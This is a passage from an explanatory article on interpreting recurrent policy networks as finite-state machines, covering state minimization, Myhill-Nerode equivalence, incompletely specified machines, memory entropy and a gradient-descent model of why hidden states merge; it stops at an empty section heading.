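# Minimal and redundant internal states in learned policies

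## Policies with memory and the smallest machine that behaves the same

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In current machine learning, it is usually a trained neural network that takes in an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and outputs an action, such as a joystick move. Some policies also keep a memory of earlier steps, which is hard to read because it is a long list of numbers that changes at every step. One way to make sense of this memory is to rewrite the policy as a finite-state machine, a diagram with a limited number of states, an action for each state, and arrows that show which state comes next for each observation.

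Researchers who do this usually get a machine with many more states than the behaviour needs. Mathematicians worked out in the 1950s what the smallest machine with a given behaviour looks like. Networks, however, are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters in small steps to reduce error. Whether this produces anything like the smallest machine is a newer and mostly empirical question.

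### Why a policy needs memory

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot that has to find its way around an office building. Many places in the building look alike, and the sensors make mistakes, so a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. A robot that chose its actions from the current observation alone would do the same thing in every place that looked the same. This problem is called partial observability, which means that the current observation does not determine the state of the world. To act well, the robot has to combine the current observation with a record of its past observations and actions.

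Kaelbling and colleagues work through a small case that illustrates how much of a record an agent needs to keep. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. It loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the problem starts again. In the textbook treatment, the agent keeps a running probability that the tiger is on the left, which is a continuous quantity. The best policy is much simpler. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then opens the opposite door.

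An agent can follow this policy with five conditions in memory. In three of them it listens (no lead, a lead of one on the left, a lead of one on the right), and in the other two, a lead of two on either side, it opens a door. If listening is accurate only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five, and the same count gives eleven conditions. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that no one knows how to bound the size of the best such controller in advance from the size of the problem.

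A trained network does not come with a list of conditions. What a recurrent network has is a hidden state, a vector of numbers $h$ that it carries from one step to the next. With $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, each step consists of two operations:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t).$$

The function $f$ computes the new hidden state from the old one and the new observation, and $\pi$ maps the new state to an action. Training fixes both functions, and afterwards only $h$ changes. Since nothing else passes from step to step, the past can affect later actions only through $h$.

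Researchers in this area hope that this continuous vector works like a short list of conditions, such as the five in the tiger problem. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) hypothesize that in many cases the continuous memory captures and updates "one or more discrete concepts". If so, someone who wants to explain the policy can study a diagram instead of many continuous vectors. Koul and colleagues acknowledge that not every recurrent policy will have such a compact description.

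### Moore machines

The diagrams in question are Moore machines, finite-state machines in which the output depends only on the current state. Peyrière (2021), in *Moore machines duality*, defines a Moore machine as a list of six things, $(Q, \Sigma, \Delta, \delta, \lambda, i)$:

- $Q$, a finite set of states
- $\Sigma$, a finite set of input symbols (for a policy, the observations)
- $\Delta$, a finite set of output symbols (for a policy, the actions)
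- $\delta$, the transition function, which takes a state and an input symbol to the next state
- $\lambda$, the output function, which assigns one output to each state
- $i$, the initial state

Let $q \cdot w$ be the state that the machine reaches when it starts in state $q$ and reads the input sequence $w$ symbol by symbol. After reading $w$, the machine outputs $\lambda(i \cdot w)$. Two machines behave the same if they give the same output after every input sequence.

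A recurrent network has nearly the same parts as a finite automaton. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines both as a "sequential machine" with a set of states, an initial state, a transition function and an output function. The set of states is finite in a finite automaton and a space of vectors in a recurrent network. Much of what follows depends only on these parts, so it applies to hidden states without first converting the network into a state diagram.

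For a worked example, take a task simpler than any game. The inputs are zeros and ones, arriving one at a time, and after each symbol the correct output is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, call this the streaming parity task and train recurrent networks on it. The outputs 0 and 1 can stand for two actions. Here is a machine with four states that does the task correctly by counting ones in cycles of four:

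| State | Ones so far | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | 0, 4, 8, ... | 0 | A | B |
| B | 1, 5, 9, ... | 1 | B | C |
| C | 2, 6, 10, ... | 0 | C | D |
| D | 3, 7, 11, ... | 1 | D | A |

The machine never makes an error. It has separate states for a count of zero and a count of two, although no current or future output depends on the difference.

### Duplicates and unreachable states

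Two states $a$ and $b$ are equivalent if $\lambda(a \cdot w) = \lambda(b \cdot w)$ for every input sequence $w$. This includes the empty sequence, so equivalent states agree on their current output as well as on all later ones. In the example, A and C are equivalent because from either state, the output after $w$ is 1 exactly when $w$ contains an odd number of ones. B and D are equivalent because from either state, the output is 1 exactly when $w$ contains an even number of ones. B and C are not equivalent because their current outputs differ.

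Equivalent duplicates are one kind of redundant state. Merging them removes the redundancy, and the merged machine is well defined because equivalent states always have equivalent successors. For example, if A and C are equivalent, and a 1 leads from A to B and from C to D, then B and D are also equivalent.

A state can also be redundant because the machine can never reach it. Suppose someone adds a fifth state X to the table, with output 1 and both arrows leading to A, and changes nothing else. No arrow leads into X, so the machine never enters it and behaves as before. X has to be deleted rather than merged, because it is not equivalent to any of the other four states. It differs from A and C immediately, and from B and D after a single 0.

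The tiger problem has unreachable states too. The first controller that Kaelbling and colleagues derive includes nodes for levels of confidence that an agent never reaches if it always starts undecided between the doors, so they remove those nodes. Reachability, unlike equivalence, therefore depends on where the machine starts. In trained networks, duplicate states cause more trouble than unreachable ones. A researcher who builds a machine from recordings of a running network sees only states that some history has reached. The recordings therefore leave out a state like X but include both A and C, which look like two separate facts about the network.

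### Reducing four states to two

The definition of equivalence covers infinitely many input sequences. A procedure by Edward Moore, after whom the machines are named, avoids checking them all by lengthening the sequences one symbol at a time. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (Bassino, David and Nicaud, 2009) describes the procedure using a weaker relation, $k$-equivalence. Two states are $k$-equivalent if no input sequence of length $k$ or less leads them to different outputs. States are 0-equivalent if they have the same output. They are $(k+1)$-equivalent exactly when they are $k$-equivalent and every input symbol takes them to states that are also $k$-equivalent.

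This gives a mechanical method called partition refinement. It deletes unreachable states and groups the rest by output. Each round then splits any group in which the same symbol takes two members to different groups. The method stops when a round splits nothing, because the next round would compare the same groups again.

In the parity machine, sorting by output puts A and C into one group and B and D into another. Call the groups Even and Odd. The check of successors looks like this:

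| State | Own group | Group reached on 0 | Group reached on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Even | Even | Odd |
| C | Even | Even | Odd |
| B | Odd | Odd | Even |
| D | Odd | Odd | Even |

The rows for A and C agree, and so do the rows for B and D. Nothing splits, the procedure stops, and each group becomes one state of the reduced machine:

| State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
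| Even (initial) | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

Parity is an easy case, since the outputs alone already give the right groups. To see the procedure do more work, change one arrow in the original table, so that a 1 in state D leads back to D instead of to A. The altered machine counts up to three and then sticks. It is right about parity up to the third one and wrong at the fourth. On a 0 every state still stays where it is, so only the arrows for 1 can cause a split:

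| State | Next state on 1 | Groups by output | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | group 1 | group 1 | group 1 |
| C | D | group 1 | group 1 | group 4 |
| B | C | group 2 | group 2 | group 2 |
| D | D | group 2 | group 3 | group 3 |

In round 1, B goes to a state in group 1 and D goes to a state in group 2, so B and D are separated. A and C both still lead into group 2, so they stay together. Round 2 separates them, because A leads to B and C leads to D, which are now in different groups. All four states end up separate, so none is redundant. Four states never need more than two rounds of splitting, since Bassino and colleagues give a limit of $n-2$ rounds for a machine with $n$ states and two possible outputs.

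The two example machines each have four states and differ in only one of their eight arrows, yet two of the original's states are redundant and none of the altered machine's are. Redundancy therefore depends on the whole diagram, and a researcher who records a single arrow wrongly can miss it.

The reduction takes little compute. Moore's procedure takes time proportional to $n^2$ in the worst case, and Bassino and colleagues prove that its average over random machines is of order $n \log n$. Hopcroft (1971), in *An n log n Algorithm for Minimizing States in a Finite Automaton*, lowered the worst case to order $n \log n$. Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010) explain in *Minimization of automata* that his method keeps a waiting list of group-and-symbol pairs that might still split other groups. It saves time because, when a group splits in two, it usually needs to add only the smaller part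 to the list. Van Rossem and Saxe apply Hopcroft's algorithm to the machines they read out of networks.

### Why there is only one smallest machine

Different machines with the same behaviour reduce to the same machine. This follows from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, whose central idea is to define equivalence between input histories without referring to any machine. Two histories $x$ and $y$ are equivalent if, for every continuation $z$, the correct output after $xz$ is the same as after $yz$. A continuation for which the outputs differ is called a distinguishing extension. For parity there are exactly two classes of histories, those with an even number of ones and those with an odd number.

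Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, give the theorem with its most important corollary. A finite machine can produce the behaviour if and only if the number of classes is finite, and that number is the fewest states a correct machine can have. Their machines output only yes or no. Peyrière proves that the smallest machine exists and is unique for Moore machines with any finite set of outputs, which is the case that applies to policies.

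Suppose that histories $x$ and $y$ lead a machine with the correct behaviour to the same state. Then, for any continuation $z$, $xz$ and $yz$ also lead it to a common state and produce the same output, so $x$ and $y$ are equivalent. All the histories that end in a given state therefore belong to one class, and we can label the state with that class. Every history ends in some state, so every class appears as a label, and the machine has at least as many reachable states as there are classes. A machine that uses the classes themselves as states is also correct and has exactly that many states. Any other correct machine of this size differs from it only in the names of its states, because the labelling matches states to classes one to one and preserves the transitions.

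For deterministic machines in which every state has a next state for every input, the minimal machine is unique up to renaming of states, and the reachable part of every correct machine maps onto it. In the example, the map sends A and C to Even, and B and D to Odd. The rule does not hold for machines with missing transitions.

### Necessary distinctions and extra ones

The labelling argument doesn't require the machine to have finitely many states, so it also applies to hidden vectors. If a recurrent network solves the parity task for all sequences, its hidden state must distinguish odd histories from even ones. If the same hidden vector could follow both an odd history and an even one, $\pi$ would give the same output in both cases, and one of the outputs would be wrong. If the network is correct only up to some length, the guarantee covers only those pairs of histories that some continuation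 separates before either sequence exceeds that length.

The theorem guarantees that a function from hidden vectors to minimal states exists, but not that it is simple. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) studies this function, which it calls a decoder, as a map from a recurrent network's hidden states to the states of the minimal automaton for the same language. A network would be very easy to interpret if its decoder only had to check the sign of one number, but a network can also behave correctly when its decoder is too complicated for anyone to write down by hand.

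A network can behave correctly while making more distinctions than the task needs. One that solves the parity task may in effect count ones in cycles of four or six, or keep the entire history. It cannot count in cycles of three, because the labels Even and Odd cannot alternate around a ring of odd length. Correct behaviour requires each of the network's states to fit under one minimal state, but it doesn't limit how many states there are. Two networks with identical behaviour can split the same minimal states differently, so the states within a minimal state need not correspond between the networks.

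Surplus states also occur in trained networks. van Rossem and Saxe extracted a machine from a network that had learned parity, treating histories with the same hidden vector as one state. The machine had far more than two states, and minimizing it produced the two-state machine above. Koul and colleagues likewise treat the raw machine as generally larger than it needs to be before minimization.

The theorem does not settle which machine training produces, what harm the extra states do, or what minimization shows about a network. The two-state and four-state parity machines both make no errors, so if gradient descent tends to produce one of them, the reason must lie in the training process. A reader of the four-state diagram could correctly report that the policy counts in fours, but this would wrongly suggest that counting to four serves a purpose. Minimization recovers the odd-even distinction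 by erasing the difference between A and C. If a network's hidden state does hold that difference, the smaller diagram describes the behaviour exactly but omits part of how the network produces it.

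## What "smallest" depends on

The Myhill-Nerode theorem identifies a unique smallest machine because it requires the machine to get every later output right after every possible input sequence. For a trained policy, an interpreter can choose what the machine must get right and after which input sequences. They might care only about the action the policy takes now, or about everything its memory could help to predict, and they might exclude the many input sequences that never occur in the policy's task. Different choices lead to different smallest machines, and some choices allow more than one.

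### Four things a memory could preserve

The preprint *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to copy an existing policy, called the expert. At the start of each episode, the arm sees two cues, each with two equally likely values. One cue indicates which side to grasp an object from, and the other indicates which slot to place it in. The cues then disappear, and the arm waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it.

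The preprint measures memory in bits. If a variable takes its values with probabilities $p_i$, its entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which comes to $\log_2 k$ bits for $k$ equally likely values. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid O)$ is the average entropy that $X$ still has for someone who knows $O$. Conditioning on the current observation matters because a policy does not have to remember what it can see. For the robot, the requirements are as follows:

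| Moment | Bits needed for the current action | Bits needed in recurrent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before the grasp | 0 | 2 |
| Grasp | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting before the placement | 0 | 1 |
| Placement | 1 | 1 |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The arm does the same thing while it waits, whatever the cues were, so the current action requires no memory. But a policy that remembered only what the current action required would have lost both cues by the time of the grasp. A recurrent policy has to keep all four cue combinations distinct until then, although each decision has only two options.

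Two other targets are common in the literature: predicting later observations, and tracking the full state of the environment. To compare all four, we can borrow a feature from another of Li and colleagues' tasks. Suppose the object has one of 512 equally likely masses, which the arm measures early on. The mass changes later sensor readings but never the expert's choice of action. Suppose also that those readings show only whether the mass is in the lighter or the heavier half. During the first wait, the four targets then require:

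| What the memory must preserve | What it has to hold | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The current action | nothing | 0 |
| All later actions | both cues | 2 |
| Later observations, for any given actions | the half in which the mass lies | 1 |
| The hidden state of the environment | both cues and the exact mass | 11 |

In this example, predicting observations requires one fact that the policy never uses, but not the two that it does, because the arm's observations after the cues disappear don't depend on those two. Prediction is therefore not just a more demanding version of reproducing actions. If the observations include a reward for choosing the correct side and slot, predicting them also requires the cues, and the figure rises to 3 bits.

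The tiger problem has no simple ordering either. Its environment has only two states, but its best policy needs five memory states. A memory that could predict what the agent would hear, however long it listened, would need infinitely many, because the probability that the tiger is on the left changes whenever one side's lead in sounds heard grows. Only five of these probabilities arise if the agent follows the best policy, so the size of the smallest memory depends on the range of behaviour as well as on the target.

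*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) examines how small a simulated environment for testing AI agents can be if the agent must be unable to distinguish it from the original. In one example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It sees only the colour of the top card and can either move that card to the back or shuffle the deck. The full state is the order of the cards, which has $13!$ or about 6.2 billion possibilities. A simulation that tracks only the pattern of red and black produces the same observations with at most $2^{13} = 8192$ states.

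Rosas and colleagues suggest an even smaller summary, the number of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle. This isn't quite enough, because the first card comes round again after thirteen moves, and predicting its colour requires knowing the order in which the colours appeared. A policy that shuffles at every step, whatever it sees, needs only one state.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often uses a target between the policy and the environment. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) groups histories by a bisimulation relation. Two histories can share a group only if, for every action, they have the same distribution of rewards and the same distribution over next groups. A driving system using these groups could ignore the leaves on nearby trees. But the condition covers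 every action, including those that a particular policy never takes, so the groups can preserve distinctions that the policy ignores.

Freed and colleagues also point out that bisimulation relations are not unique, because putting each history in its own group satisfies the definition. A memory that stores the entire past is therefore sufficient by this test. Only the coarsest such relation is minimal, and an objective that rewards only sufficiency does not push a network toward it.

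### Which histories can share a memory state

Someone explaining what a policy does will usually want to preserve its later actions. This can mean preserving the ability to predict those actions in advance, or only the ability to choose them correctly when the time comes. Suppose the arm sees the placement cue again just before it places the object. Predicting during the wait which slot it will use requires remembering the cue, but acting correctly at placement does not. Li and colleagues adopt the second meaning, so a distinction has to stay in memory only while no later observation will restore it before use.

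They make this precise with a relation between histories called compatibility. Let $U_t(h)$ be the set of continuations that can follow history $h$ at step $t$, where a continuation $u$ consists of the next action and the next observation. Write $hu$ for the longer history. At the last step $T$, two histories are compatible if they have the same current observation and the expert chooses actions with the same probabilities after both. At earlier steps, $h \sim_t h'$ holds if that condition is met and

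$$hu \sim_{t+1} h'u \quad \text{for every } u \in U_t(h) \cap U_t(h').$$

Compatibility compares two histories only on the intersection, the continuations that can follow both, whereas Myhill-Nerode equivalence compares them on every continuation. If the placement cue is about to reappear, a history with the cue "left" and one with the cue "right" will be followed by different observations. The two histories share no continuations, so they are compatible, and the policy can forget the cue until it reappears.

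Li and colleagues' main theorem applies when compatibility is transitive, meaning that $h_1 \sim h_2$ and $h_2 \sim h_3$ always imply $h_1 \sim h_3$. The relation then divides histories into classes. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the class of the current history, $C_t$ the state of a recurrent memory that reproduces the expert exactly, and $G_t$ the part of the past that determines the current action. The theorem states that

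$$\min H(C_t \mid O_t) = H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t) \ge H(G_t \mid O_t).$$

The proof adapts the labelling argument for ordinary machines, treating the observation and memory state together as the machine's state. Two histories that share both must lead to the same action probabilities, and any continuation that can follow both histories takes the memory to the same new state. Working backwards from the last step shows that the two histories are compatible. If compatibility is transitive, the observation and memory state determine the class, so the memory's conditional entropy cannot be lower than that of the class.

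For the other direction, the classes can serve as the memory, because the current class and the continuation determine the next class. This choice reaches the minimum at all steps simultaneously, giving the sequence 2, 1, 0 in the robot task.

The theorem assumes that the history determines how the expert acts, which fails if the expert has private information. The assumption holds when the "expert" is a trained network being explained, since the network's choices depend only on its inputs. Transitivity of compatibility is the more serious condition. It holds whenever histories with the same observation and the same current behaviour also have the same possible continuations, as in the task of the robot with two cues. The hidden-mass task violates this sufficient condition because light and heavy objects lead to different readings, but compatibility is still transitive there, and the mass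 takes up no memory. Under a stricter relation that also required the same possible continuations, storing the mass would take one bit.

### Machines with missing arrows

Circuit designers encountered the non-transitive case decades ago. Li and colleagues relate their problem to Paull and Unger's 1959 paper *Minimizing the Number of States in Incompletely Specified Sequential Switching Functions*. An incompletely specified machine leaves the next state or output undefined for some pairs of state and input, usually because that input never occurs in that state.

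In a small example, a robot starts in a state whose action is "look" and sees a red, white or blue lamp, which takes it to state $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ respectively. It waits in all three states. After a red lamp, a bell may ring and the robot should then go left, but if the same bell rings after a blue lamp, it should go right. After a white lamp, the bell never rings, and a buzzer sends the robot back to the start.

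| State | Action | Next on bell | Next on buzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ (red) | wait | left | never occurs |
| $s_2$ (white) | wait | never occurs | start |
| $s_3$ (blue) | wait | right | never occurs |

With the start state and the states for "left" and "right", the machine has six states. We can merge $s_2$ with either $s_1$ or $s_3$, because in each case no column contains entries for both states. We cannot merge $s_1$ with $s_3$, because a bell would then have to lead to both "left" and "right". The smallest machine therefore has five states, and we can build it in two ways, with the white lamp leading to the same state as either the red lamp or the blue lamp.

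The two machines behave the same way on every sequence that occurs in the task. If the bell rang after a white lamp, however, one would send the robot left and the other would send it right, and nothing in the original table favours either choice. No renaming of states turns one machine into the other, so the uniqueness result for complete machines does not hold here.

The blank entry for $s_2$ explains why compatibility is not transitive. Equivalence is transitive because equivalent states have the same entries, but compatible states only need to have no conflicting entries. A blank conflicts with nothing, so $s_2$ is compatible with both $s_1$ and $s_3$, which conflict with each other. Filling in the blank with "left" or "right" would make $s_2$ incompatible with one of them, leaving no choice of which to group it with. Chains of equivalent states can safely be grouped, but grouping this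 chain of compatible states would put $s_1$ and $s_3$ together, and the robot would sometimes go the wrong way.

If two states are merged and an input leads from one to $t_1$ and from the other to $t_2$, then $t_1$ and $t_2$ must also be merged, but they may be incompatible. A valid grouping therefore requires that all members of each group be compatible and that the groups remain consistent after every shared continuation. Li and colleagues call this a closed compatible state assignment and prove that these assignments correspond exactly to the recurrent memories that reproduce the expert without error.

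Minimizing a machine with missing entries is much harder than ordinary minimization. In the ordinary case, Moore's and Hopcroft's procedures can keep splitting groups of states until nothing changes, because there is only one right answer. With missing entries, an early choice about one state can rule out a better merger elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite Pfleeger's 1973 paper *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines* for the result that finding the fewest states is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on all large cases. They add that this result does not settle how hard it is to minimize entropy.

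Their calculations illustrate the practical difficulty. In one task, an agent walks through two halls while a hidden drift pushes it sideways, and its observed position keeps revealing the drift. With three possible drifts, there are up to 384 histories at a single step, and an exact search did not finish within 25 minutes.

Li and colleagues instead bounded the answer from both sides. For the lower bound, they drew a graph with a line between every two incompatible histories and treated memory states as colours, so connected histories had to have different colours. For the upper bound, they built a working memory by merging greedily and checking the result. The bounds met at 2 bits in the first hall and 1 bit in the second, for every number of drifts they tried between three and thirteen. Remembering the drift is unnecessary in these instances, but the method doesn't guarantee that the bounds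 will meet in others.

### Counting states, bits or dimensions

Minimization algorithms for machines minimize the number of states, while Li and colleagues minimize entropy. When compatibility is transitive, the same memory is smallest by both measures. Every correct memory determines the class, so none can have fewer states or lower entropy than a memory that stores only the class.

When entries are missing, different machines can be smallest under the two measures. Suppose four histories, $a$ to $d$, all lead to waiting, and then one of three signals arrives. A dash marks a signal that never occurs after that history.

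| History | Frequency | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 45% | left | – | – |
| $b$ | 5% | right | left | – |
| $c$ | 5% | – | right | left |
| $d$ | 45% | – | – | right |

The memory needs at least two waiting states, and the only way to get down to two is to merge $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$. Each merged state then occurs half the time, so the memory has an entropy of 1 bit. Merging $a$ with $d$ and leaving $b$ and $c$ separate takes three states, but the merged state occurs 90% of the time, so the entropy is only about 0.57 bits. The two-state memory gives a smaller diagram, but a training method that penalises bits would favour the three-state one.

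The difference arises because rare and common states add equally to a count, whereas entropy depends on how often each situation occurs. Entropy can therefore change even when the policy does not. If all four histories were equally frequent, the two-state memory would still have an entropy of 1 bit, but the three-state memory would have 1.5 bits and would be larger by both measures.

*AI in a vat* considers machines with random transitions and adds a measure called the canonical dimension. For a machine with $n$ states, each pair of an input sequence and an output sequence defines a vector with one entry per state. The entry is the probability that the machine produces those outputs if it starts in that state and receives those inputs. The canonical dimension is the largest number of linearly independent vectors among all such pairs. If it equals $n$, no machine with fewer states can behave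 the same way.

If the dimension is below $n$, there is redundancy that state merging may be unable to remove. A variant of the two-cue robot illustrates this. After the wait, let a signal call for either the grasp or the placement, never both, after which the robot sees a new pair of cues. Its memory during the wait then has to support these responses:

| Remembered cues (grasp, placement) | Probability of grasping from the right | Probability of using the right slot |
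|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0 | 0 |
| left, right | 0 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 |
| right, right | 1 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so no two states can merge. Randomness cannot reduce the number of states either, because every response is certain and a random mixture of different rows would leave at least one response to chance. An ordinary machine therefore needs four states, which have an entropy of 2 bits when the cues are equally likely. But the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first, so three rows are enough to calculate all the responses, and the canonical dimension is three.

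The smaller description requires a weight of minus one on the state "left, left". Rosas and colleagues call machines that allow such weights generalised transducers, and they show that these can always be reduced until no linear redundancy is left. But they describe the resulting models as opaque, and nobody can simulate a state with a probability of minus one. In the original task, where the arm both grasps and places, all four dimensions are necessary. The sequence "grasp from the right, then use the right slot" has probability one for the last row and zero for the others, so the last row is no longer a combination of the rest.

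For ordinary machines with random transitions, merging equivalent states can stop before it reaches the smallest machine, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that constructs the smallest one directly. The smallest model is unique again if it may use only information available from the past. They call such models predictive, and prove that merging equivalent states turns each of them into the same machine, called the $\epsilon$-transducer. Citing work by Loomis and Crutchfield, they note that the predictive model with the fewest states also has the lowest entropy, which is not always true of world models in general. However, the restriction to past information can make the model much larger. For example, the tiger problem's two-state environment has a predictive model with infinitely many states.

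### Choosing a target for a trained policy

An interpreter who wants a diagram of a policy should preserve its responses to later observations and count states. A machine that preserves only the current action cannot be run forward, because it may have dropped a cue before the cue was needed. Environment states and predictive models describe the world. They help show whether a network remembers more than it acts on, but their size is a poor measure of the policy's complexity. Entropy is a reasonable measure of how much a memory holds, provided the interpreter also reports how often each situation occurred. Linear dimension can show that no smaller machine exists, but the smaller description it points to may have no readable states.

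The remaining choice is which inputs to include. Unlike a table with blanks, a trained network has an update function $f$ that gives a next hidden state for any observation in any hidden state, including a bell after a white lamp. An interpreter who can run the network can therefore fill in the missing entries. If every entry is filled in and the behaviour needs only finitely many states, the smallest machine is unique again. It may be larger, though, because it has to reproduce the network's responses to situations that never arise in the task, and there is no reason to expect those responses to be orderly.

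Often the interpreter has only recordings, as with machines extracted from play of Atari games such as Pong. The minimization algorithm then fills the remaining blanks in whatever way reduces the number of states. A reader of the lamp diagram might conclude that the policy treats white like red, when an equally small machine treats white like blue. But every machine that reproduces the recordings separates red from blue. When the data are incomplete, these forced separations are the part of a smallest machine that an interpreter can safely attribute to the policy.

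## Why gradient descent merges some equivalent states and leaves others

In van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks, many histories came to share a hidden vector during training, while others that could have merged stayed separate. The loss, the measure of error that gradient descent reduces, does not require merging. It depends only on the network's outputs for the training data, so a network that keeps every history separate can bring it to zero, just as the minimal machine can. Histories are also unlikely to merge often by chance, because a vector of 100 numbers has plenty of room to keep them apart. Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation, the most detailed one available, starts from the fact that the network's functions are continuous.

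### Why an error can pull two vectors together

A continuous function gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose two histories have the same target output, their hidden vectors are close, and the network already gives the correct output for one of them. Moving the other vector toward the first also moves its output toward the target. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the error by bringing the vectors together, even though the loss doesn't include the distance between them.

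Once the two vectors coincide, the network treats the two histories alike from then on, since it carries nothing else forward.

The network can also correct the error by leaving the two vectors where they are and changing the output function to give the right answer at both. Whether the histories merge depends on which of these changes happens faster.

### A model of two histories

Van Rossem and Saxe compare the speeds by modeling a single pair of histories with hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$. They assume that $N$ different continuations follow both histories in the training data. For continuation $i$, a smooth function $y_i$ maps the hidden vector at the end of the history to the network's prediction at the end of the continuation. The correct outputs are $y^*_{1,i}$ for the first history and $y^*_{2,i}$ for the second.

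In a real network, the same parameters determine all of these vectors and functions. The model ignores this and lets gradient descent adjust each of them freely, on the assumption that a large network is flexible enough to come close to doing so. It also treats each $y_i$ as linear in the small region around the two vectors. Three numbers are then enough to describe the pair:

- the squared distance between the hidden vectors, $\|dh\|^2$, where $dh = h_2 - h_1$
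- the squared difference between the two predictions, $\|dy_i\|^2$, averaged over the continuations
- an alignment term $w$, the average of $dy_i \cdot (dy_i - (y^*_{2,i} - y^*_{1,i}))$, which is positive when the predictions differ by more than the targets do and negative when they differ by too little

Each number has its own equation. In the first, the squared distance shrinks at a rate proportional to $w$, so the vectors approach each other when their predictions are too different and separate when their predictions are too similar. In the second, the difference between the predictions changes both because the vectors move and because the functions $y_i$ become steeper or flatter. The third gives the resulting change in $w$. The equations depend on no other property of the network, so they can be solved by themselves.

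The solution gives the squared distance at the end of training:

$$\|dh(\infty)\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{high}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A_{\text{high}}^2 + A_{\text{low}}^2},$$

with

$$A_{\text{high}} = D_0 - rS_0, \qquad A_{\text{low}}^2 = rT.$$

Here $D_0$ is the initial squared distance, and $T$ is the squared difference between the two targets, averaged over the continuations. $S_0$ is the initial squared slope, the average of $\|dy_i\|^2$ divided by $\|dh\|^2$, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to a difference between the vectors. The factor $r = N\tau_y/\tau_h$ compares the learning speeds of the hidden vectors ($1/\tau_h$) and the functions $y_i$ ($1/\tau_y$), and it grows with the number of shared continuations.

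If the targets differ after even one continuation, $A_{\text{low}}$ and the final distance are both above zero, so the pair cannot merge. If the targets always agree, $A_{\text{low}}$ is zero, and the final squared distance is $A_{\text{high}}$ when that is positive and zero otherwise.

For a pair with matching targets, the squared distance and the squared slope fall together, and learning stops when either reaches zero. The sign of $A_{\text{high}}$ shows which reaches zero first. The squared slope falls by $1/r$ for each unit the squared distance falls. The slope falls more slowly when $N$ is large because training updates each function $y_i$ from only one continuation, but updates the hidden vectors from all of them.

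For example, suppose the two learning rates are equal, the initial squared distance is 1 and the initial squared slope is 0.25. With two shared continuations, $A_{\text{high}} = 1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, so the slope reaches zero before the vectors merge, and they stop at a squared distance of 0.5. With eight continuations, $A_{\text{high}} = 1 - 8 \times 0.25 = -1$, so the vectors merge. In both cases, the predictions become equal.

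### Which pairs merge

The starting values depend on the lengths of the histories and their continuations. When the initial weights are small, each recurrent update shrinks the squared distance between two hidden vectors, on average by some factor $G$ below 1. If the shorter history has length $m$, both vectors have been through at least $m$ updates, so their initial squared distance is roughly proportional to $G^m$. The slope shrinks in the same way over the steps between the end of the history and the prediction. If the shortest shared continuation has length $n$, the initial squared slope is roughly proportional to $G^n$.

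With these values, $A_{\text{high}} < 0$ says that a constant times $G^m$ is less than another constant times $N G^n$. Collecting the constants into one number $C$ gives van Rossem and Saxe's merger condition. Two histories merge if their targets agree after every shared continuation and

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}.$$

The condition predicts which pairs merge more easily, but not the exact length or amount of data at which merging begins, because $C$ depends on the architecture and its value is unknown.

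A policy that chooses an action at every step has a target immediately after each history, so $n = 0$. If $G = 0.5$, the factor $G^{n-m}$ is $2^m$, which is 4 for a history of length 2 and 256 for one of length 8. For example, with $N = 10$ and $C = 500$, the right-hand side is 40 for the short history and 2,560 for the long one. The short history therefore stays separate, while the long one can merge. Short histories tend to stay separate because their vectors start far apart, so the network has time to flatten its output function between them.

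This comparison holds $N$ fixed, but in the parity data longer histories have fewer continuations. The training set contains every sequence of up to ten symbols, so two histories of length 2 share 511 continuations and two of length 8 share only 7. The table shows the size of the effect.

| Length of both histories | Shared continuations $N$ | $N \cdot G^{-m}$ for $G = 0.5$ | $N \cdot G^{-m}$ for $G = 0.1$ |
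|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 511 | 2,044 | 51,100 |
| 5 | 63 | 2,016 | 6,300,000 |
| 8 | 7 | 1,792 | 700,000,000 |

The condition gives long histories no advantage at $G = 0.5$, where the two effects almost cancel, but a very large one at $G = 0.1$. The initial weights in the parity experiment were small enough to shrink distances to roughly a tenth or less at each step, so the prediction about short histories applies there.

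The condition also matters for machines with missing arrows. In the lamp example, the smallest machine merges the state after a white lamp with the state after a red or a blue one. But the white and red states share only the current action, waiting, because different signals follow them, so $N$ is 1 and the pull between their vectors is weak. On this model, gradient descent has little tendency to exploit missing arrows as a minimization algorithm does.

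### What the parity networks did

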